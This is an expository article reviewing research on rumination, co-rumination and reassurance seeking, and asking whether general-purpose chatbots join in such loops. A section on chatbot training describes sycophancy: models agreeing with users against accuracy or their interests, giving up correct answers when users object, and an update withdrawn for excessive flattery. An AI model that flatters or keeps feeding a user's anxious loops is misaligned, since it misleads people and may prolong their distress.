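# Chatbots as partners in rumination and reassurance seeking

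## Repetitive negative thinking, and how people bring it to chatbots

Repetitive negative thinking is recurrent, unproductive thinking about problems or bad feelings that is hard to stop. Almost everyone does some of it, for instance by replaying an awkward remark on the way home from a meeting and again in bed. Psychologists study it because people with depression and anxiety do a great deal of it, and because it may prolong those conditions. People also do it aloud, with friends, partners and therapists. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some people have also done it with chatbots, which reply at any hour and as often as someone writes.

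Repetitive negative thinking has two main forms, worry and rumination. Worry is about bad things that might happen. For example, a student might lie awake going through everything that will follow if she fails Thursday's exam. Rumination is repetitive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences, and is mostly about the past. A man whose relationship ended in the spring might ask himself every evening why he still feels so low and what is wrong with him.

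Obsessions and compulsions are closely related to rumination. An obsession is an unwanted, recurring thought, such as worrying on the way to work that the stove is still on. A compulsion is an act or mental ritual meant to relieve the distress, such as driving home a third time to check. When obsessions and compulsions take up a lot of time or impair someone's life, clinicians call the condition obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Unlike a compulsion, which brings relief at least for a while, rumination often brings none.

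### Response styles theory

Much of the research on rumination goes back to Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, an American psychologist who proposed in 1987 that how people respond to a low mood affects how bad it gets and how long it lasts. In her response styles theory, the harmful response is rumination, which means focusing passively and repeatedly on the symptoms, their causes and their consequences. She proposed that doing something pleasant or absorbing instead was healthier. People who ruminate often believe they are making progress, and they ask how they came to feel this way because they expect the answer to help.

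Two decades later, Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Rethinking Rumination*. They found good support for the idea that rumination worsens depression, increases negative thinking, interferes with problem solving and erodes support from other people. The evidence for some other predictions was weaker. Rumination predicts who becomes depressed more consistently than it predicts how long a depression lasts. People who report distracting themselves are not reliably less depressed, although dozens of experiments show that pleasant distraction lifts a depressed mood at the time.

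The usual measure of rumination is the Ruminative Responses Scale, which lists 22 things people do when they feel sad or down. Respondents rate each one from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). Items such as "think about how sad you feel" resemble items on depression questionnaires, so part of the correlation between rumination and depression could come from this overlap. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) dropped 12 items for this reason and analysed the other ten, using data from 1,130 Californian adults interviewed twice, a year apart.

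The ten items fell into two groups of five, brooding and reflection. Brooding is a gloomy, passive comparison of how things are with how they should be ("Why can't I handle things better?"). Reflection is a deliberate attempt to understand, for example by writing down one's thoughts and analysing them. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, brooding correlated at .44 with depression at the time and at .37 with depression a year later. The figures for reflection were .12 and .08. When Treynor and colleagues adjusted for everyone's starting levels, brooding still predicted somewhat more depression a year later, and reflection predicted slightly less. This is weak evidence that reflection helps, because the result appears only after the adjustment and the raw correlation was positive.

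Still, the distinction between reflection and brooding applies directly to chatbot use. Typing out one's thoughts and analysing them is very close to a reflection item on the scale, but a user can just as easily type "Why do I always react this way?", which is a brooding item. An hour with a chatbot could be spent on either, and researchers cannot tell which by counting messages.

### One process across many disorders

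Nolen-Hoeksema's work was about depression. Other researchers studied worry, most of them starting from generalised anxiety disorder. In *Repetitive Negative Thinking as a Transdiagnostic Process*, Ehring and Watkins (2008) argued that both groups were studying the same process. Repetitive negative thinking is high in many disorders, researchers who directly compared worry with depressive rumination had mostly found similarities, and the thinking appeared to help cause emotional problems to persist. In their view, the process is "transdiagnostic", meaning that it stays the same across disorders while the topic varies.

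If repetitive negative thinking is the same process whatever its topic, a questionnaire should be able to measure it without mentioning a topic. Ehring, Zetsche and colleagues (2011), in *The Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ)*, built one with 15 items, each rated from 0 to 4. Three items cover each of five features: the thoughts repeat, they intrude, they are hard to break off, the person finds them unproductive, and they crowd out other things. A typical item reads "I keep asking myself questions without finding an answer". Scores correlated at about .7 with the standard measures of both rumination and worry, and more strongly with brooding than with reflection. Out of 60 possible points, patients with depression averaged 38, patients with anxiety disorders 36, and people without a disorder 28. Patients with other diagnoses, a small and mixed group, scored no higher than people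 without a disorder, which does not fit well with the idea of a process common to all disorders.

A larger study also counts against the single-process view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Worry and Rumination* (Stade and Ruscio, 2022) pooled 719 correlations from 233 studies with 69,305 participants. Worry and rumination correlated at just over .5, or about .6 after correction for measurement error. Stade and Ruscio took a value of around .7 as a rough sign that two concepts are redundant, so they concluded that worry and rumination are closely related but distinct. Findings about one therefore apply only imperfectly to the other, and applying them to obsessions and compulsions requires an even larger assumption.

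### How well it predicts depression and anxiety

In *Repetitive negative thinking as a predictor of depression and anxiety*, Spinhoven, van Hemert and Penninx (2018) followed 1,972 Dutch adults for three years. The factor shared by questionnaires on perseverative thinking, rumination and worry predicted more severe symptoms, as well as depressive and anxiety disorders that persisted or came back. The aspects specific to rumination or worry added less. These associations shrank greatly after the analysis adjusted for age, gender, education and how ill people were at the start. The study could not show whether repetitive negative thinking makes healthy people ill, because only 10 of the 442 participants with no history of these disorders became depressed. It also excluded people whose main diagnosis was OCD.

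In *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning*, Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues (2025) found that repetitive negative thinking correlated at .36 with later symptoms of depression and anxiety across 21 longitudinal samples. After controlling for initial symptoms, the association fell to .11, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in later symptoms. The association between symptoms and later repetitive thinking was significantly stronger, at .17. Better-conducted studies tended to find a weaker link between the two.

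Experiments provide stronger evidence that repetitive negative thinking causes distress, at least briefly. Ehring and colleagues and Stade and Ruscio both note that when researchers induce worry or rumination in the laboratory, participants' mood drops and their anxiety rises. Whether the effect adds up over months is much less certain. Distress also leads to repetitive negative thinking, and this effect is the stronger of the two, which complicates any study of chatbot users. A person who types the same regret into a chatbot every night may be doing so because they are getting worse for some other reason.

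### How a general-purpose chatbot works

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, made for tasks from recipes to programming. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, the model continues text but doesn't reliably answer the user, so developers train it further on human ratings. In the classic procedure, people pick the best of several answers to the same message, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model until the second model predicts that people would approve of its answers.

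Raters judge an answer by their immediate impression of it. The basic procedure doesn't check how a user felt a week later or whether they came back with the same question.

A well-known side effect is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2022 and 2023. They found that assistants from several companies gave up correct answers when users objected, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched the user's opinion over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI partly attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

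Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, cite earlier research in which sycophantic advice about a personal conflict left people less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 US adults talked regularly with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one that did neither. They counted how often people asked the chatbot for a judgement, a decision or the words for a personal message, instead of asking for help in working these out. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

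The difference is small, and it did not grow over the three weeks. Agreement alone cannot explain it, since the contradicting chatbot had the same effect as the affirming one. Perhaps people ask for more opinions when a chatbot gives firm ones, whether it agrees with them or not. The analysis did not measure rumination.

The length of a conversation also matters because the model generates each reply to fit the conversation so far, up to some limit. Forty messages into a conversation about a betrayal, the model is working almost entirely from the user's account of it and its own earlier replies.

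Without memory between conversations, a chatbot starts each chat with no record of earlier ones, so someone who asks the same question on ten evenings seems to be asking it for the first time each evening. Several products now keep notes on their users or search old chats. This could let a chatbot recognize a repeated question, but it could also carry a user's bleak interpretation of events from one day's conversation into the next. Both possibilities are inferences from the design, not measured effects on users' thinking.

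### How many people do this, and what they ask

In the United States, 13 to 17 million adults and 5.4 million young people used general-purpose models for mental health needs as of 2025, according to estimates cited in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026). This is a small share of all chatbot use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Roughly 6% of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, a broader category in which health and wellness was a leading subject. The two categories differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

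Surveys that count people give much higher numbers: 24% and 35% in two samples of US adults, and 49% among US adults with a past or present mental health condition. These figures are compatible with the lower ones from conversation logs, because someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets all week and for a breakup on Sunday night is counted in the survey, but the breakup is only a small share of their logged conversations. Survey estimates also depend a good deal on how mental health support is defined, and one review that Bernaerts and colleagues mention found estimates from 3% to 70%.

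Their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, covered 349 Belgians who had used chatbots in this way. Among the 276 from the general public, 82% talked about personal concerns and 55% about situations in their social lives. About 16% did so daily and 27% weekly. Conversations most often lasted 5 to 15 minutes, though 18% of respondents said theirs lasted more than half an hour. The most common reason, which 70% gave, was that the chatbot is always available. One respondent used it for "advice and reassurance concerning certain thoughts", and another did not want to burden friends and family with their worries. Of those in psychological treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist.

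These volunteers answered an open call for users, so the frequencies describe keen users rather than the public. The 73 psychology students in the same survey used chatbots for this purpose far less often. None did so daily, and more than two thirds did so rarely.

Cheng and colleagues looked at how people worded their questions. In two public collections of chatbot messages, people asked for a verdict in more than nine in ten requests about understanding themselves or others, or about whether something was right or fair. One of the paper's examples is "Does this text mean that she is upset?" Hardly anyone asked for several possible interpretations. The researchers also obtained 140,834 messages from the chat histories of 52 regular users, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict, a decision or a script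 rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, while the number of messages doubled each year.

Many of these questions, such as whether a partner means well or whether a past decision was right, have no answer that anyone could confirm. Cheng and colleagues argue that chatbots may encourage rumination because they will keep analysing such questions from every angle. The researchers did not test this, and neither their counts nor the surveys record how often a person returns to the same question.

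Such returns are what make a loop: distress, asking or telling, short relief, and then the distress again. Two people can keep one going through co-rumination, long talk that dwells on bad feelings, or through reassurance seeking, in which one person asks again after the other has already answered. The concern about chatbots is that they now take the other person's place, and it consists of three links, each of which could fail separately:

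1. People bring loops to chatbots, and not just passing troubles or practical questions.
2. Chatbots go along with the loops, by answering again, agreeing, or continuing the analysis.
3. Going along makes the loops last longer than they would have lasted otherwise.

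## How two people keep a problem going by talking about it

Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the idea of co-rumination in 2002 to address a puzzle about girls' friendships. Girls confide in friends more than boys do and describe their friendships as closer. Close friendships are supposed to protect against depression and anxiety, yet from adolescence onwards girls have more of both than boys do. Rose proposed that some of girls' confiding was rumination carried out by two people.

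By her definition, the friends rehash the same problem, speculate about its causes and consequences, dwell on the negative feelings that go with it, and encourage each other to keep talking about it. The talk does not move them towards a solution. The problem can be anything, but Malamut and Andrews (2026) note in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* that friends co-ruminate more when it involves other people. A typical example, from *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, is a girl's fight with her boyfriend, which her friends go over from every angle.

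Rose's Co-Rumination Questionnaire has 27 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("really true") with a close friend in mind. Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, give two. In one, the friends try to figure out everything about a problem, "even if there are parts that we may never understand". In the other, the friend "always tries to get me to tell every detail about what happened". Malamut and Andrews used a statement about continuing to talk about a problem "even after we both know all of the details". This is perhaps the clearest sign of co-rumination, because by then neither friend is learning anything new.

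Rose gave the questionnaire to 608 pupils in the third to ninth grades, aged roughly 8 to 15. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships and also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, and only the girls' scores rose with age. Statistically, the girls' higher co-rumination helped to account for both their closer friendships and their greater distress.

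According to Calmes and Roberts's summary, Rose found that co-rumination's overlap with ordinary rumination explained its link with distress, and its overlap with self-disclosure (telling someone personal things) explained its link with friendship. This could mean that talking with a friend makes people ruminate more, and the rumination makes them feel worse. It could also mean that people who ruminate a lot do it in company as well as alone, and the friend makes no difference. Much of the later research bears on which explanation is right.

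### What the listener does

Suppose Leila tells her friend Maja that a classmate has left her out of a birthday party. Maja asks what happened, as any friend would. Then she asks who is going, who told Leila, and exactly what the classmate said on Monday. After a few minutes Maja knows the whole story, and they could move on to what Leila might do, or to something else.

Instead, Maja suggests that the classmate may still be angry about what happened in March. Neither girl can check this, but it gives Leila something new to think about, and she remembers something that fits. Maja wonders what it will mean for the class trip, so they go through who would share a room with whom. Leila says she feels humiliated. Maja says she would too, that it was a horrible thing to do, and that the same girl once snubbed her. Leila now feels more upset and better understood, and she goes back to the beginning,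 saying she still can't believe that nobody told her.

Maja is never unkind, and she mostly does what people expect of a good friend, but each of her replies gives Leila a reason to keep talking. Her questions draw out more detail, her theories give Leila new things to worry about, and her sympathy confirms that the problem is as bad as it seems. Leila probably expects the talk to help. According to *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination* (Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022), people who co-ruminate want to understand their problems and feel better.

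People who co-ruminate may take turns being the one with the problem. Calmes and Roberts asked 345 American college students separately about conversations on their own problems and on the other person's. For closest friends, the two scores correlated at .87, so students who co-ruminated more about their own problems also tended to do so more about their friend's. For parents, the correlation was .66. Malamut and Andrews asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with. The pupils reported more co-rumination with classmates who had named them in return (3.6 on a five-point scale) than with those who had not (3.1). A chatbot has no problems of its own to discuss, which is one reason to ask whether it can co-ruminate.

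Listening can also be bad for the listener. In *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships*, Schwartz-Mette and Rose (2012) studied 274 pairs of friends over six months and found that depressive symptoms spread from one friend to the other. Co-rumination statistically accounted for some of this spread, but ordinary self-disclosure did not.

### What happens during the conversation

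Some researchers have studied the immediate effects of problem talk by bringing pairs of friends into the laboratory. In *The Relationship between Cortisol and Social Stress in Late Adolescent Girls' Friendships*, Byrd-Craven (2007) randomly assigned female college students and their friends either to discuss a problem or to do a task with no social content, and measured their cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Friends who co-ruminated more, particularly those who dwelt on negative feelings, had higher cortisol afterwards than friends who co-ruminated less and friends who did the other task.

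Byrd-Craven assigned friends to discuss a problem but did not tell any of them to co-ruminate. Those with the worst problems may have been more stressed and also dwelt on them more, so the dwelling itself may not have raised their cortisol. The same caution applies to her research on women friends described in Live Science's *Bonding Over Problems Can Make Women Anxious*. Cortisol and activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight, rose in women who dwelt on each other's problems but not in those who talked about problems without dwelling on them.

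A brief rise in cortisol is not harmful in itself and may play a part in friendship. In *The role of co-rumination and adrenocortical attunement*, Rankin, Swearingen-Stanborough and colleagues (2018) studied how closely cortisol levels moved together in pairs of women friends. Friends whose levels moved together more closely before a conversation co-ruminated more, and co-rumination predicted how closely their levels moved together afterwards. The researchers suggest that this may help women friends to bond.

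Tudder and colleagues ran what they call the first experiment to directly manipulate co-rumination. They recruited 172 pairs of friends at a university in the American Midwest and randomly chose one person in each pair to talk for eight minutes about their most serious current problem. They told both friends in 90 of the pairs to stay on the topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dig into negative emotions. The other 82 pairs talked as they normally would. Afterwards everyone rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 7.

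| Average rating, both friends together | Talked naturally | Told to co-ruminate |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conversation stressful and upsetting | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Ruminated during the conversation | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Felt that the friend understood and cared | 6.2 | 6.4 |

The differences are small, and even the friends who co-ruminated did not find the conversation very stressful. Friends who talk naturally about a serious problem also co-ruminate to some extent, so the experiment compared more co-rumination with less. The experiment is still the best evidence that co-rumination itself causes some distress, at least for a few minutes.

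The effects also depended on who had the problem. Listeners felt more understood when the pair co-ruminated, but the people describing a problem felt equally well understood in both groups. Among women, the instructions to co-ruminate made listeners ruminate more, but those with the problem ruminated just as much when talking naturally. In the first minute, however, women describing a problem had a greater increase in blood vessel resistance if they had been told to co-ruminate, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they felt threatened. This reaction faded quickly as the conversation went on.

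Tudder and colleagues took measurements during and just after the conversation, so they could not tell whether anyone lay awake that night thinking about the problem, or whether friends who talk like this every week end up more depressed.

### What happens over months

In a 2007 study of longer-term effects, Rose, Carlson and Waller questioned 813 pupils from the same four grades as in the original research, then returned six months later. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start had greater increases in symptoms of depression and anxiety, and their friendships also became closer. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but no increase in symptoms. Pupils with more symptoms, and those with better friendships, also went on to co-ruminate more. This would make co-rumination partly self-perpetuating in girls, since it predicts the distress and closeness that in turn predict more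 of it.

Other results are mixed. Starr and Davila (2009), in *Clarifying co-rumination*, followed 83 girls in early adolescence. Those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms at the time, but co-rumination did not predict later changes in these symptoms. With only 83 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* cites a study of identical twins in which differences in co-rumination predicted differences in anxiety. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, so genes and upbringing are unlikely to explain the whole link.

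In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, co-rumination is only weakly correlated with symptoms. Spendelow and colleagues (2017) covered 38 studies of 12,829 children, adolescents and young adults. The correlations ranged from .14 to .26, depending on the symptoms measured, and all came from data collected at a single point in time. The most recent meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025), covered 66 studies with 27,794 participants and found a correlation of .13. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depressive symptoms between people. Treynor and colleagues found a much stronger link between depression and brooding, which people do alone.

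In *A meta-analysis on Co-Rumination*, Lai, Ren and Tao (2018) found a correlation of .15 between co-rumination and symptoms. It fell to .08 once they controlled for how much people ruminated on their own, so talking to a friend appeared to add very little to what someone already does alone. However, the lower figure could understate the effect of talking. If going over a problem with a friend makes a person think about it more afterwards, controlling for rumination removes part of the harm that the talking has done. Tudder and colleagues cite research in which co-rumination did lead to more rumination alone.

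The averages also hide large differences between people. Malamut and Andrews mention recent research in which some adolescents only benefited from co-rumination, some were only harmed and others experienced both. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents and asked about co-rumination with online friends. Social anxiety generally predicted later depressive symptoms, but among the more socially anxious adolescents this link was weaker if they co-ruminated. A friend who wants to hear every detail may be helpful to someone who finds it hard to talk to people at all.

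Most of this research is about schoolchildren and students. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (2026) examined a representative sample of adults and notes that earlier researchers looked mainly at friendships among children and adolescents. Dong and colleagues found that the link between co-rumination and depressive symptoms was weaker in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults, so the figures for teenagers may understate the link in adults, who make up much of the chatbot audience.

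The emphasis on girls also needs some qualification. In Lai and colleagues' meta-analysis, girls and women scored more than half a standard deviation higher on co-rumination than boys and men, and the gap was much larger in adolescents than in adults. But most researchers ask people about a friend of their own sex. Tudder and colleagues point to a study without this restriction that found no sex difference, possibly because men more often confide in women.

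### Why people keep doing it

Rose (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Co‐Rumination*, describes co-rumination as a trade-off, which may help explain why people continue even if it makes them feel worse. It is associated with symptoms of depression and anxiety, but also with good relationships, presumably because the friends share so much with each other. The benefit is easier to see than the harm. Lai and colleagues found that co-rumination correlated at .42 with relationship quality, almost three times its correlation with symptoms.

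The timing probably matters too. Leila feels closer to Maja while they are still talking. If she is a little more miserable by Thursday, she can easily blame the party instead of the conversation. Tudder and colleagues argue that the closeness rewards people for co-ruminating, so they do it again. None of these researchers measured whether friends really fail to notice the harm.

Putting a feeling into words doesn't necessarily get rid of it, though many people believe it does. People tell someone about most of their emotional experiences, often on the same day and more than once. Bernard Rimé, a Belgian psychologist, has studied this behavior for decades and calls it the social sharing of emotion. In experiments he ran with his colleague Emmanuelle Zech, some participants talked in detail about an upsetting event from their past while others talked about something trivial. Those who talked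 about the upsetting event found the conversation more beneficial, but when the researchers later asked how much the memory still upset them, they had recovered no better than the others.

Rimé's explanation is that sharing a feeling does two separate things. A sympathetic listener immediately gives the speaker comfort and a sense of belonging. Getting over the event usually requires the speaker to see it differently or to give up a goal that it has blocked, which sympathy alone does not bring about. So venting does help people feel less alone with a problem, but they are mistaken when they take this relief as a sign that the problem itself now troubles them less.

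Friends can also come away from co-rumination thinking that they have made progress. In one laboratory study, pairs of friends discussed a problem for eight minutes, then watched the recording and rated their own co-rumination every 30 seconds. The more both friends had got stuck in co-rumination together, the more responsive they found each other and the more they saw the problem as solved. Some of them may have reached a useful insight. But eight minutes of talk doesn't end a quarrel with a landlord or a boyfriend, and if the friends feel that they are making progress, they have a reason to continue the same conversation the next day.

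People do not always choose to co-ruminate. Quartz's *If you're going to vent about your problems, do it right* describes a friend of the writer who said they sometimes did not realise they were obsessing over a problem or asking their friends to do it with them.

### Talk about COVID-19

The trade-off between closeness and distress does not always appear. *Stop talking about it already!* (Stone and Veksler, 2022) surveyed 345 adults, most of them American women, during the first lockdowns in spring 2020. Those who co-ruminated more about COVID-19 had more depressive symptoms (a correlation of .32) and more anxiety (.34). Both correlations are about twice the usual size. But co-rumination was unrelated to how supported people felt, and those who did more of it were slightly lonelier.

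Talking about a threat that everyone shares may involve little of the personal confiding that brings friends together. Anxiety and loneliness may also have led people to talk more about the virus. Stone and Veksler questioned everyone only once, so they could not decide between these explanations.

The rest of the evidence on such talk is inconsistent. Stone and Veksler cite an earlier study in which talk about COVID-19 also seemed harmful, but its findings at different time points contradicted each other. They also mention initial evidence that co-rumination by text message and phone is associated with better friendships but not with anxiety. This is relevant to chatbots because people mostly type to them. But those messages and calls were with friends, which may explain the better friendships more than the medium does.

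### How it differs from ordinary support

These findings don't mean that people should keep their problems to themselves. Malamut and Andrews measured separately how many classmates pupils discussed problems with and how much they co-ruminated with them. Pupils who had more people to talk to had slightly fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety (a correlation of −.12), while those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms (.22). Both groups were more satisfied with their friendships. When the researchers repeated the survey two to four weeks later, co-rumination was still associated with more symptoms, but the association between more classmates and fewer symptoms appeared only after they adjusted for age and gender.

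*Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* also found that adolescents who felt well supported by their best friend had less anxiety, depression and stress, while those who co-ruminated more had more of all three, after adjustment for earlier distress. The two effects were similar in size. A teenager who co-ruminates with a supportive best friend could therefore be both helped and harmed by the friendship.

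Judging from the questionnaire, support and co-rumination begin in the same way. One person describes a problem, and the other asks about it and sympathises. They differ later, when both people know what happened and the conversation either moves on or repeats itself. It can move on without a solution, since a bereaved person may have nothing to solve, and telling the same story several times can be a normal part of grieving. The questionnaire also has no cutoff score at which support becomes co-rumination. Malamut and Andrews write that much is still unknown about when a friend's support helps and when it hurts.

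## How reassurance relieves doubt and then brings it back

When someone seeks reassurance, they ask whether something they fear is true, and the other person says it isn't. The exchange often takes about ten seconds, while co-rumination can last a whole evening. Everyone asks for reassurance now and then, and one answer is usually enough. Psychologists are interested in people who ask again after getting an answer, sometimes many times a day.

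Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, separate reassurance from support. A person who wants support admits to feeling distressed and wants help coping with it, as in "Will you sit with me for a bit?" A person who wants reassurance wants to feel more certain of being safe and asks someone who seems to have the relevant information, as in "Are you sure the iron is off?" The researchers interviewed ten patients with OCD and ten with health anxiety, a persistent fear of having a serious illness. Five of those with health anxiety could not tell the two apart, because they saw reassurance as a form of support.

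### One round of the loop

Suppose Tomas is driving home and feels a small bump near a crossing. It was almost certainly a pothole, but he thinks, "What if I hit a cyclist?" Most people occasionally have thoughts like this and soon forget them. Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder*, argues that the key to obsessions is how people interpret such thoughts, usually as a sign that something they do or fail to do could cause harm. Tomas concludes that someone may be lying in the road and that it will be his fault if he does nothing. By the time he parks, he feels sick with fear.

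In the kitchen he describes the bump to his wife, Ana, and asks whether he could have hit someone. She says he would have noticed, and his fear drops at once. Her answer gives him information and also means he is no longer alone in deciding that nothing happened. Seven of the ten patients with OCD told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that they sought reassurance partly to share or hand over responsibility. One would call people into the bathroom to look at a tap that was supposedly acting strangely, so that someone else would be the last to look at it.

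Twenty minutes later, Tomas remembers that the radio was on and thinks he might not have noticed hitting someone after all. Ana didn't know about the radio when she answered, so her answer no longer seems to count, and he asks her again. He could do this all evening, because any answer leaves something out and Ana cannot prove that he didn't hit anyone. One patient with OCD described how the doubt returns: "it just wells back up in you". Another patient, who had health anxiety, often thought of new questions for the doctor as soon as she left the consulting room.

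### Why relief strengthens the urge to ask

Psychologists explain the repetition by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment.) If a pill stops someone's headache, they will probably take it again for the next one. Similarly, Tomas's fear drops within seconds of asking, so he is more likely to ask the next time he is afraid. The doubt returns only after a while, so it looks like a new problem rather than a result of having asked. Asking relieves it again, which strengthens the habit further.

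Asking also prevents Tomas from finding out what would happen if he waited. In the mid-1970s, the psychologist Stanley Rachman and his colleagues ran a series of experiments that Salkovskis considers crucial to the development of treatment for OCD. They provoked patients' urges to wash or check, then had the patients hold off. The discomfort and the urge faded by themselves, usually within a few hours. Someone who always asks straight away never experiences this and credits the answer alone for the relief. *The Mediating Effect of Reassurance-Seeking Behavior* makes a similar point, that rituals can reduce anxiety but people who keep performing them do not learn to tolerate it.

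One finding from the interviews does not fit this explanation easily. Of the ten patients with health anxiety, only half felt any better after getting reassurance, yet eight sought it every day. Perhaps occasional relief is enough to keep them asking, since habits that are rewarded only some of the time are hard to break. Asking may also keep fear from rising, since all 20 patients interviewed said they typically became more fearful when they could not get reassurance.

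### How patients ask, and how they feel afterwards

In an early test of the idea, *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, Salkovskis and Warwick (1986) studied two patients with what doctors then called hypochondriasis and now usually call health anxiety. They proposed that asking for reassurance and checking one's own body keep the preoccupation going. They tracked the short-term and long-term effects of medical reassurance on each patient, and the results fitted their model. A treatment designed to eliminate reassurance then worked quickly. A study of two patients can show that the loop exists, but not how common it is.

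In a later and larger study, *Patterns of Reassurance Seeking and Reassurance-Related Behaviours in OCD and Anxiety Disorders*, Kobori and Salkovskis (2012) gave a new questionnaire about reassurance seeking to 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder (recurrent, sudden attacks of fear) and 52 without a disorder. Both groups of patients sought reassurance more often than the people without a disorder. Those with OCD asked more intensely and carefully than the other two groups and were more likely to try to reassure themselves.

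Both groups of patients also recalled that their discomfort and urge to ask returned after the relief. The people without a disorder recalled no significant return. This suggests that reassurance does not start a cycle of doubt and asking in everyone, and that someone who asks a friend whether a mole looks normal will usually be satisfied with the answer. However, these findings rely on people's memories, and nobody observed them while they asked.

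In the interviews, patients in both groups wanted the helper to look confident and to show that they had thought about the question. Patients with OCD typically listened very closely and watched the helper's face and body for signs of doubt. Those with health anxiety paid less attention, and some dismissed the answer almost immediately. They tended to want doctors and medical tests, which no patient with OCD mentioned as ideal. When a helper refused to answer, most patients in both groups kept asking or found someone else.

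### Checking, and why it weakens trust in memory

Much of the experimental evidence is about checking, which resembles asking for reassurance because both are attempts to make sure a danger has passed. Rachman (2002), in *A cognitive theory of compulsive checking*, proposed that people check compulsively when they feel a special responsibility for preventing harm but are unsure whether they have prevented it. How long and intensely they check depends on how responsible they feel, how likely the harm seems and how serious it would be. These factors multiply each other, so a small chance of fire can keep someone at the stove for an hour if they feel responsible for a whole block of flats.

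Rachman also argued that checking doesn't end because it makes people feel even more responsible, makes the harm seem more likely and lowers their confidence in their memory. The threat has no certain end either, since a house that is safe at noon could still burn down at three.

Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, tested the part about memory with a virtual gas stove. Healthy volunteers turned on, turned off and checked three of its six gas rings. They then said which rings they had checked and rated how vivid and detailed their memory was and how much they trusted it. Half then checked various combinations of rings for 20 rounds, while the other half checked virtual light bulbs. Everyone then took the stove test again.

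Both groups still remembered well which rings they had checked. But those who had checked the stove over and over had much less vivid and detailed memories of the last check, and they trusted these memories less. Van den Hout and Kindt propose that repetition makes the task familiar and automatic, so people take in less of what they see, remember it in less detail, and distrust the memory. Many people have the same trouble remembering whether they locked the front door this morning, because they lock it every morning.

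The effect has held up well. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 experiments with more than 1,600 participants, only 93 of whom had OCD. Repeated checking lowered memory confidence, vividness and detail by almost 0.9 standard deviations each, a large effect. It also lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, a drop that most of the individual experiments had not detected. People who have checked many times are right to trust their memory slightly less, but their trust falls much further than their accuracy.

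Adam Radomsky and colleagues found a similar effect when they had people without OCD check a real stove rather than a computer simulation, as described in *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory* (Jarrett, 2006). But the cause may be repetition in general rather than checking itself. In an experiment with 113 participants, reported in *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), people who repeatedly used a virtual stove without checking it also came to distrust their memory.

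*To check or not to check*, Haring's 2005 thesis, tested Rachman's theory directly and got mixed results. First, 110 students and patients read descriptions of situations in which harm was possible and rated how they would react. Their ratings strongly supported the role of responsibility and of the likelihood and seriousness of harm. Haring then had 44 students and 20 people with OCD check things at home while an experimenter guided them by telephone. Whether they checked once or repeatedly, they ended up feeling less responsible, thinking harm less likely and less serious, and trusting their memory more. This is the opposite of what Rachman's account of endless checking predicts.

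The two sets of results may describe different stages of the cycle. Haring compared people's feelings before and after checking, so her ratings may have measured the relief. Van den Hout and Kindt compared memories of an early check with memories of a late one, which is closer to the problem of someone lying in bed trying to recall whether they turned off the gas. Neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether they felt a need to check again the next day.

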